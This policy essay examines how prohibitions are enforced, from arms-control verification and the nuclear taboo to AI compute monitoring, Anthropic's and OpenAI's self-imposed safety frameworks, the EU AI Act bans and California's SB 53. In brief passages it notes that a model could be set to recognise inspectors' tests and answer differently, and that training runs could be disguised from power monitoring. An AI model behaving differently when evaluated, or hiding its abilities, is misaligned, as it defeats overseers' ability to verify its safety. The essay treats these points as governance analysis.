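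Monitoring can also reveal so much that the watching state would gain more by using what it learned to attack or build up its own forces than by keeping the deal. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring reveals enough to deter cheating without endangering the state being monitored. Spies and satellites may provide enough information that neither side has to admit inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman use Iraq as an example of what happens when no such level exists. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the programs also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

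The great powers limited large warships between the world wars because spies could easily see a battleship under construction. They failed to limit armies and air forces. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its forces were, a weakness the head of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". During the Cold War, satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union count missile silos without visiting them, which made the SALT I agreement possible.

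American negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They settled for limited inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

The theory explains these cases well, although Coe and Vaynman chose them and had to infer from documents how severe each government thought the trade-off was. The theory also fits Mahley's two objections to the biological weapons protocol. If he was right, no level of inspection was both revealing enough and safe enough. But governments can exaggerate the danger to their secrets when they don't want inspectors. Soviet leaders eventually concluded that their military had resisted inspections mainly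 to hide waste and incompetence.

### Restraints that held without a sanctioning body

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although no international body has the power to punish one that does. This record is probably the best evidence against the idea that prohibitions need automatic penalties. Nuclear-armed states have also never accepted a general treaty banning the use of nuclear weapons.

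The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of this restraint to a nuclear taboo, a shared belief that using such weapons is abhorrent. Her main evidence comes from wars in which fear of retaliation should have mattered least. The United States fought North Vietnam and Iraq, neither of which had nuclear weapons, and accepted defeat in Vietnam without using its own. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained about the taboo and wanted to remove it, which suggests that it already constrained people who did not share it.

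The rival explanation is deterrence. The United States and the Soviet Union each expected a nuclear attack to bring a devastating reply, which can explain why they never attacked each other. Deterrence less easily explains why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, though American leaders did worry about drawing in China or the Soviet Union. Nuclear weapons were also often less useful than they seem. Before the 1991 Gulf War, General Colin Powell had his staff study their use against Iraqi troops and learned that it would take a considerable number to seriously damage one armored division in the desert.

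Survey experiments also give some reason to doubt how strong the taboo is. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found in 2013 that Americans' support for a nuclear strike on a terrorist laboratory rose sharply when they read that it was twice as likely to succeed as a conventional one. However, survey respondents do not face the consequences of the decision. Tannenwald's account and the deterrence account could both be partly right, and researchers cannot separate them with only one Cold War to study.

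The non-use of nuclear weapons has two advantages that most prohibitions lack. Everybody would know about a nuclear explosion within hours, so detection is almost certain. And the line between no use and some use is an obvious focal point in Schelling's sense, whereas a limit on the size of the bombs would not be. A state considering whether to cross the line also has to expect a response from others, even though no treaty specifies one.

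The warship limits and SALT I also operated without inspectors or a body that could impose sanctions. The naval treaties restrained the building of large warships for more than a decade, until political changes in Japan and Germany led both countries to abandon the limits. Several European states have also recently withdrawn from the treaty banning landmines. These cases are evidence against the claim that discretionary enforcement quickly ruins a prohibition, but only where other states could see a serious violation in time to respond.

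### What outsiders can see of AI development

An international ban on certain AI development would need something as visible as a battleship. The best candidate is computing hardware. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how small a data center can be before outsiders lose sight of it, measuring size in H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip:

| Size in H100-equivalents | What outsiders can see |
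|---|---|
| 10,000 | Uses about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling equipment that satellites can recognize |
| 1,000 | Has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-meter shipping container |

The figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that a state trying to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might succeed. Researchers have used sales records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Even after further tracing, perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies can make them.

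A ban on large training runs is much harder to verify when governments set a lower limit. Existing proposals would prohibit runs above various totals between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. Running at about 40 percent of their top speed, 1,000 H100 chips could reach the lowest of those limits in a month, at a site too small for satellites to pick out. Reaching the highest would take 10,000 H100s about eight years. Governments would also have to keep lowering any limit, because better algorithms let developers produce the same dangerous capability with less computing power.

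Inspectors who know about a data center still have to find out what it is doing. When it trains a large model, its chips alternate between calculating and exchanging data roughly once a second, which makes its power use rise and fall in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a power meter outside the operator's control could detect nearly all undisguised training runs and, over a day of observation, most disguised ones. The most effective disguise made training considerably more expensive. However, they tested the method only on simulated data, and other work with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms.

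Public access to a model makes its behavior easier to observe, but it reveals little about models that a company or army keeps to itself. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a dishonest developer might recognize the inspectors' questions and have the model answer them differently. Tests of a finished model also can't show everything about how the developer trained it.

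Research inside companies may be the hardest activity to observe. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips. He considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. Larger experiments are easier to find, and researchers often need them to check that an idea works at scale.

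For research, Scher therefore relies more on people. His 28 possible measures include interviews, rewards for whistleblowers, and inspectors who work full time inside AI companies, much as US nuclear regulators have kept resident inspectors at power plants since 1978. He also expects a ban to work partly without detection, because most companies and scientists obey the law. He guesses informally that criminalizing frontier research would reduce the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. This obedience would not help much against a government running a secret project, because the researchers would be obeying their government, as Biopreparat's employees were.

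Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually combine six largely independent kinds of evidence: security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. A cheater will look for the weakest part of any system, so relying on several kinds of evidence is safer than relying on one. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start fairly soon, but developers could probably get around the technical methods until engineers substantially improve them.

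*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that physical inspections of data centers can often substitute for the missing technology. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that states will also resist these inspections most, since the same buildings hold valuable models and perhaps military work. Baker and colleagues propose a partial solution, similar to the missile-factory sensor, in which secure hardware would run an agreed test on a secret model and report only whether it passed. Some chips already have such features, but current versions are probably hackable.

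Better detection would not solve the problem that Syria exposed. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say what should follow a violation, and Baker and colleagues treat enforcement as a separate step. The options they list, such as sanctions, export controls and attacks, would hurt the states that used them, so those states would have the same reasons to hesitate as other enforcers. One exception is hardware that blocks prohibited work, because it stops the violation without anyone deciding on a penalty. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any such use of the hardware, to prevent abuse.

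### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have made the most progress toward an international AI prohibition in talks on weapons that can select and attack targets without human control. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to draw up possible rules by 2028. It did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules on killer robots, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks take place under a convention whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on firmer rules, and that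 activists called the result watered down. The countries developing the most advanced weapons can therefore stop a binding prohibition from being written. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without them, but it would not bind the states whose weapons cause the most concern.

Verification would be difficult even if they joined. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and the technology is common in both armies and the civilian economy. AI fits that description. Autonomous weapons are also hard to identify, because a drone that needs a person's permission to fire can look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner may be able to change one into the other with a software update. Inspectors would probably have to examine the software, which a military has strong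 reasons to keep secret.

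## AI companies that enforce their own limits

An AI company that limits its own conduct can find out what its models can do without inspectors, because its staff run the tests and can look at anything they like. But the company also interprets the results, and it loses money if it concludes that it has to stop.

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. The framework's best-known promise was that the company would pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic loosened this commitment in successive versions of the policy before giving it up in February 2026.

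### The promise of 2023

The first RSP sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Each higher level required better protection against misuse and theft of the model's weights.

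Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the requirements for the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, calls this promise perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

The procedure came close to an automatic consequence. Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and also every three months. It designed the tests to give a warning slightly before a model reached the level of ability that worried the company. If a model triggered a warning, the company would respond as follows:

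1. If the safeguards for the next level were ready, it would switch them on and continue training.
2. If they were not, it would pause training and investigate whether the test had been too cautious.
3. If the test had been too cautious, it would write a better one, update the policy and resume.
4. If the model really was close to the next level, it would wait until it had defined that level and put the necessary security in place.
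5. If the model had already passed the next level, it would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

Under Anthropic's policy, the pause came before any argument about whether it was necessary, so delay hurt the company, much as preclearance made delay hurt the southern states. But Anthropic itself decided whether a test had been too cautious, and its board could amend the policy.

The only exception was for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, which AI could help to stop. The company would loosen its restrictions only after consulting governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as it could.

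Anthropic also ruled out lowering a model's safety level because competitors had released equally dangerous models, an excuse that later became important. The fact that other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote in a footnote, "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It could lower the level for other reasons, such as an improvement in the world's defenses against biological weapons. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

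### How the escape clause grew

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported several minor lapses. For example, it had completed one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that the lapses had created very little risk and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility. The next version allowed six months between assessments instead of three.

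Anthropic missed its own deadline by three days and responded partly by extending it. The delay hardly mattered, and the company argued plausibly that the shorter deadline had led to rushed tests.

The same revision, in October 2024, made one of the triggers discretionary. Originally, a model that could copy itself and survive on its own would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), the revision made this ability a checkpoint that would prompt more evaluation "rather than triggering higher safety standards automatically". Anthropic had decided that the ability was less dangerous at that level than it had first thought.

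In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic still promised to pause if a model needed stronger security than the company could provide. It would not train another model of equal or greater ability until that security was in place. But its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, could approve temporary substitutes that gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic expected that with these substitutes it would rarely need harsher steps, such as withdrawing a model.

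The new escape clause was much broader. It applied if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. In that case, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would add little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

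This nearly reversed the 2023 footnote, because a competitor's recklessness could now be an excuse for Anthropic to be less careful. The condition also became harder for outsiders to check. Governments would probably know about an emergency serious enough to meet the 2023 clause, but few people outside two competing companies could judge whether their safeguards were equivalent.

OpenAI gave itself a similar option in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

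These conditions would stop OpenAI from simply copying a careless competitor. Outsiders could see whether it had made the announcement, but OpenAI judges the other conditions itself. When several companies have clauses like this, one reckless developer can allow all of them to relax their limits at the same time.

### Two small changes in 2025

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models that belonged to the level below. Instead, it promised only to reconsider its list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, arguing that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels.

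In May, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which already did not require protection against highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. The new version also excluded sophisticated insiders in general and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came from many people using an unprotected model, and that they were more likely to bypass a model's safeguards than to steal the model. Later that month, it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

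Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That sentence showed no change, but safeguards now had to protect against fewer attackers to count as adequate. The narrower standard may well have been right for the models of the time, but Anthropic chose it just before having to meet it.

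### What replaced the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, replaced the general promise with steps the company would take by itself and recommendations for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop a well-equipped state from stealing a model, for example, appears only among the recommendations. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

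The company did keep some unconditional commitments. It promised to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, including classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports, both of which were new.

Anthropic's roadmap lists safety goals with target dates, which the company describes as public goals rather than hard commitments, and it grades its own progress. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed this in October 2026, almost three months early. This is some evidence that a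 company will pursue a goal without the threat of a pause, though Anthropic chose the goal partly because it looked achievable.

Anthropic has to explain in each Risk Report why the benefits of its models justify the risks. The report covers all of its public models and some that it uses only internally. The *Risk Report* published in August 2026 spends about sixty pages on the danger that models might act against the company's intentions, and includes a review of that assessment written by Anthropic's own model, Claude.

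Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether each assessment is good enough. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must also approve. Outside experts have to review a report only if it covers a model above a very high threshold and Anthropic has removed information readers would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review.

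Some promises to delay survive, but they depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | To delay as necessary until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | To delay as necessary until its own safeguards are at least as good |
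| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Competitors are close behind and careless | No promise to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" it |

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The first two promises are also the easiest to keep, since a company with a clear lead can wait without falling behind, and a company whose competitors are all careful loses less by being careful too. The old promise mattered most in the last situation, where a company would also gain the most by breaking it.

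In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the policy's starting point has changed. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if its competitors were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if its competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. Both policies could in theory lead to the same safeguards, but Anthropic will often be unsure what its competitors are doing, and that uncertainty now leaves the weaker safeguards in place instead of the strong ones.

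### Did the penalty discourage honest findings?

Holden Karnofsky, whose primer on if-then commitments described the general idea, had joined Anthropic by then and led the rewriting of the policy. He believed that outsiders had treated the original as more binding than he meant it to be. He argued for changing it on the grounds that the threat of a pause made it harder to assess models honestly, that the company could not build the required safeguards in time, and that pausing alone would do little good.

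Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop training for a long time. Karnofsky reported enormous pressure to conclude that models fell short of those thresholds, or that the safeguards would be ready in time, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. A severe penalty is of little use if it discourages the people responsible from finding that a limit has been crossed. Levinson identified this problem in courts, where a burdensome remedy gives judges a reason to find that nobody has violated a right.

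The record partly supports this claim. In May 2025, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that a model needed them, though it had not shown that the model did. Those safeguards were practical to adopt. The thresholds for AI research were harder to apply. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Anthropic's new policy replaced that threshold.

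That threshold has in fact changed several times:

| Version | What counts as crossing a threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or can dramatically speed up AI progress |
| March 2025 | The same two abilities, as separate thresholds |
| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
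| July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further |

The July version defines doubling precisely. If AI developers normally achieve a ninefold improvement each year from larger training runs and better algorithms combined, doubling the rate means an 81-fold yearly improvement (9 × 9). Anthropic also specified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI merely prevented a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have reduced the yearly improvement to threefold, but automated research kept it at ninefold. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress (3 × 3 = 9) without crossing the threshold.

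Anthropic explained this by saying that the threshold is supposed to detect an accelerating feedback loop. It also admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". The company had already given up its general promise to pause before the July revision, so pressure to avoid a pause can't fully explain the changes. The ability is also hard to define. But crossing the threshold still has some consequences under the new policy, so some pressure remains.

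Even if Karnofsky is right about the pressure, Anthropic could have relieved it by keeping the penalty and having somebody else assess its models. Instead, it removed most of the penalty and kept making the assessment itself. The pressure exists because the people who assess the model work for the company that would have to stop. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic will still be "grading its own homework". Anthropic itself writes that third parties should ideally decide whether every developer's case for safety is good enough. An outside assessor would still have faced ambiguous evidence, but would have had less reason to interpret it in Anthropic's favor.

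### Were the safeguards out of reach?

Second, Karnofsky claims that the higher safety levels required protection that Anthropic could not achieve before it expected to need it. The company's leaders thought that models had a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within about two years. According to Karnofsky, preparing for the earlier ASL-3 standard had motivated people because they could see how to meet it, while the higher levels discouraged them because they seemed so far out of reach.

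Anthropic (2026) supported this claim with a report from the research organization RAND, which describes its highest security level, SL5, as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. But Williams and Freund note that the standard Anthropic moved into its recommendations is SL4, one level lower. The RAND quotation doesn't show that SL4 was impossible. SL4 may still have been impossible for a company growing as quickly as Anthropic, which is closer to what Karnofsky argued.

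Anthropic already knew that the safeguards might be difficult. In 2023 it warned that complying might require research breakthroughs, and it promised to pause if it could build a dangerous model but couldn't protect it. If the safeguards turn out to be unattainable, that is a reason to pause as promised, unless pausing would be a mistake for some separate reason. The second claim therefore depends on the third.

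### Would a lone pause reduce the risk?

Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said it would also lose the ability to research the most advanced models and to influence the rest of the industry. The company conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky also argued that the evidence of danger is unclear. He had once imagined that a company would reach a clear danger line, stop, and persuade governments to act. Instead, Anthropic found itself in what it calls a zone of ambiguity. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low. Slower experiments haven't shown that the risk is high either, and by the time they finish, more powerful models are available. A company that paused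 on such evidence might seem to be raising a false alarm.

Williams and Freund agree that the collective problem is real, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. But they argue that a pause would have credibly shown that the company took the risks seriously, and might have helped get other companies and governments to act. A Risk Report that called the danger unacceptable but still justified releasing the model would get much less attention. In Schelling's terms, people have reason to believe a warning when the company has to give something up to issue it.

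Nobody can settle this disagreement from the record, because Anthropic never stopped a major model under its old promise. The answer probably also depends on whether the company is ahead of its competitors. A pause by the leader slows the frontier at least until somebody catches up, but a developer far behind changes very little by pausing. Anthropic accounts for this in its new policy by still promising to delay when it has a clear lead.

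The claim that restraint by one company accomplishes little is also in some tension with Anthropic's reason for existing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which a leading company's good practices spread because employees and customers prefer that company. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. If this works for inexpensive safeguards, it might work to some extent for a pause, although competitors have far more to gain by ignoring one.

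Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the new policy but came to see it more favorably. Anthropic could have kept the promise and stopped, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They preferred the last option because using the escape clause would have encouraged the company to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. They also thought Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was, and that other companies might cite its example without offering extra transparency in return.

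Their argument for honesty is persuasive if Anthropic was never going to pause, but the promise was useful even though the company never had to carry it out. Anthropic says the old policy led it to develop better classifiers and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. Karnofsky expects that embarrassment over missed goals will motivate employees almost as well as the threat of a pause. The early results from the roadmap are encouraging, but they don't yet include a goal that would have required a large sacrifice to meet.

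The way the promise ended fits the argument that discretion causes decay, except that Anthropic foresaw the conflict and changed the policy "before we reach these higher levels", instead of breaking the promise once it became unbearable. Karnofsky thought that abandoning the promise at the last moment would have encouraged other companies to treat theirs as disposable. He may be right, but early changes like this also mean that when a self-imposed prohibition fails, outsiders are more likely to see the company amend it than dramatically breach it.

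### When Anthropic held back anyway

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The pause came nine months after the company dropped its promise to pause. On December 2, Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current. Under that version, Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit, a point the company had clarified in April after readers found the February text unclear.

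This counts against the idea that companies hold back only when a rule forces them to. But the new pause is narrower than the old promise, which also covered training. Amodei still considers it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop developing AI, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. He wants to slow down, and he published the announcement with proposals for legislation that would also bind his competitors. The pause is also too recent to show whether Anthropic would keep to it after a competitor released a better model.

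Anthropic's refusal to lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons for the Pentagon is a different kind of case because the pressure came from a powerful customer. Anthropic knew what the Pentagon was asking for without having to measure an uncertain capability, so it could simply refuse, and everyone could see whether it had given way. This may make a limit on how customers use a model easier to defend than a limit on how capable the model can become. But Google and OpenAI abandoned their bans on military uses, so a clear limit is not enough if the company no longer wants to keep it.

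Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 is probably the most instructive case, because a written rule clearly influenced the decision. Under its 2024 policy, the company had to show that a model was safely below a threshold. If it couldn't, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Doubt therefore led to stronger safeguards, just as doubt about a new voting rule once left the old rule in force.

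By February 2026, after another nine months of research that included a large laboratory trial, Anthropic still could not say whether the biological risk was high. If its policy had required proof of danger before the safeguards applied, the company might still have been waiting for that proof. The uncertain finding was surely also easier to accept because the safeguards didn't require the company to stop work. Anthropic's 2026 policy still places the burden of proof on developers at the higher thresholds, but mostly as recommendations to the industry.

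## AI prohibitions enforced by public authorities

A public authority has less reason to hesitate before enforcing a prohibition than a company enforcing its own limits, because it doesn't lose money when the activity stops. But an authority has limited staff, answers to politicians, and can usually choose which breaches to pursue.

American courts rarely interfere when an agency decides not to enforce a law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to intervene because it had never approved the drugs for that purpose. The agency refused. The Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review such refusals, because the agency knows better how to use its staff, whether it is likely to win, and whether a case fits its priorities. The Court added that Congress can limit this freedom by giving an agency guidelines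 to follow.

A high maximum fine is a poor guide to what a breach will cost a company. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of 7 percent, or €700 million. If the authority pursues one breach in twenty and usually imposes a tenth of the maximum, the expected fine per breach is €3.5 million.

Some laws don't specify a penalty. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) discusses a statute that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The statute has no enforcement clause of its own, so the state's attorney general has to decide whether and how to enforce it. xAI still went to court to block it, which suggests that companies don't ignore a law just because its penalty is uncertain.

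### The EU's banned practices

Article 5 of the EU AI Act originally banned these practices:

- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm
- scoring people on their social behavior, if this leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras
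- inferring people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation
- identifying people in public places in real time for law enforcement, for instance by facial recognition, with a few exceptions for serious cases

The ban on collecting facial images is fairly close to a bright-line rule, because an investigator mainly has to find out where a company got them. The ban on manipulation is partly a standard, since someone must judge which harms are significant.

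A company that breaks one of these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company, the limit is the lower of the two. These fines are not automatic, and the authority has to consider factors such as how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether it was intentional.

The bans took effect long before anyone had the power to enforce them. The dates come from the Act and from the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026):

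| Date | What began to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The bans |
| August 2, 2025 | The rules on fines, and the duty of each government to have named its authorities |
| August 2, 2026 | The rules for enforcing the bans |

For the first eighteen months, people harmed by a banned practice had to rely mainly on the courts. The Commission considered that they could ask national judges to enforce the bans directly.

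National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check whether products comply with EU law, can now open cases. Anyone can complain to one of them. The authority has to take the complaint into account, but the Act doesn't oblige it to open a case. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions.

In May 2026, the European Commission reported that governments were still designating their authorities, nine months after the deadline for doing so. Governments also told the Commission they had too little practical experience to judge whether the bans worked. By early December 2026, the enforcement rules had applied for only four months, so it is too early to judge the bans by the number of fines.

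The bans are at least difficult to weaken. The Commission can change the Act's list of high-risk uses, which are allowed if companies meet certain requirements, but only the EU's legislators can amend the bans in Article 5. Most governments that took part in the Commission's 2025 consultation saw no need to change the bans. One suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or spread malware, but the Commission thought other EU laws covered the danger well enough.

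Legislators nevertheless added a ban on "nudification" systems, which create fake nude images of real people. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and took effect on December 2, 2026. The amendment that introduced it, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties would have imposed costs on many more companies than the bans. The expansion of the absolute bans is some evidence that a prohibition does not necessarily weaken when nobody is enforcing it, though the bans may have survived partly because they had not yet cost powerful companies much.

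### When a government breaks the ban

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament effectively banned Pride marches and allowed the police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Marchers risked fines of up to 200,000 forints, or about €500. Article 5 of the EU AI Act lets police identify people in real time only for purposes such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating someone suspected of a serious crime, and identifying people who attend a banned march is not among the permitted purposes.

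Civil liberties groups argued that the Hungarian law violated Article 5, but whether it did depended partly on how soon police identified people. The Act regulates facial recognition after an event but does not ban it. It counts short delays as real time, so police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes before searching a database. Officers who photographed a march and identified the marchers days later would have a better argument that the ban did not apply.

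More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June anyway, and the police later announced they would not punish attendees. This removed the most obvious occasion for a court to decide whether the ban applied. The march also took place more than a year before the rules for enforcing Article 5 took effect.

Those rules may not help much in a case like this one. Hungary's government chooses the authority that would investigate its police, and the Act lets each country decide to what extent its authorities can fine public bodies. The European Commission can take a government to the EU's Court of Justice, but it doesn't have to, and the court held in *Star Fruit v Commission* (1989) that individuals cannot force it to. The Commission also needs governments' cooperation on other matters, so it has some of the same reasons to hesitate as a state that suspects a treaty partner of a violation.

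### California makes companies keep their own promises

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) doesn't ban particular practices. It requires large AI developers to write safety frameworks and then holds them to what they wrote. It applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. These companies must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it
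- review the framework every year, and publish any material change with reasons within 30 days
- publish a report when they release a new frontier model
- send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally
- report critical safety incidents to that office, usually within 15 days
- avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or their compliance

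A violation can cost up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the attorney general can sue for this penalty.

An earlier California bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that he signed SB 53 the next year only after its supporters had softened it to overcome industry objections.

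SB 53 makes it harder for a company to break a promise quietly, but the company can still promise less. Its framework has to cover certain topics, such as how it decides that a model is too dangerous, but the company largely chooses what to say about them. If keeping a promise becomes expensive, the company can change it, publish its reasons, and comply with the new version. The penalty for breaking promises may even encourage vaguer ones, much as a burdensome remedy can lead judges to define a right more narrowly. However, the duty to publish reasons should at least reduce silent revisions.

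### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without the safeguards the framework required at that rating. Those safeguards are supposed to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

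*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the framework required these safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report published with the model. It had found, through tests and the judgment of internal experts, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

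The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the framework before the release. It also doubted the finding about autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already had the best results in the world on tests of how well models complete tasks on their own. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and thought the wording was clear enough.

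Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. SB 53 has no equivalent rule for safety frameworks, so a company can at least argue for the interpretation that suits it. A judge might reject OpenAI's interpretation, but only if the attorney general brings the case. The Midas Project cannot itself sue for the penalty.

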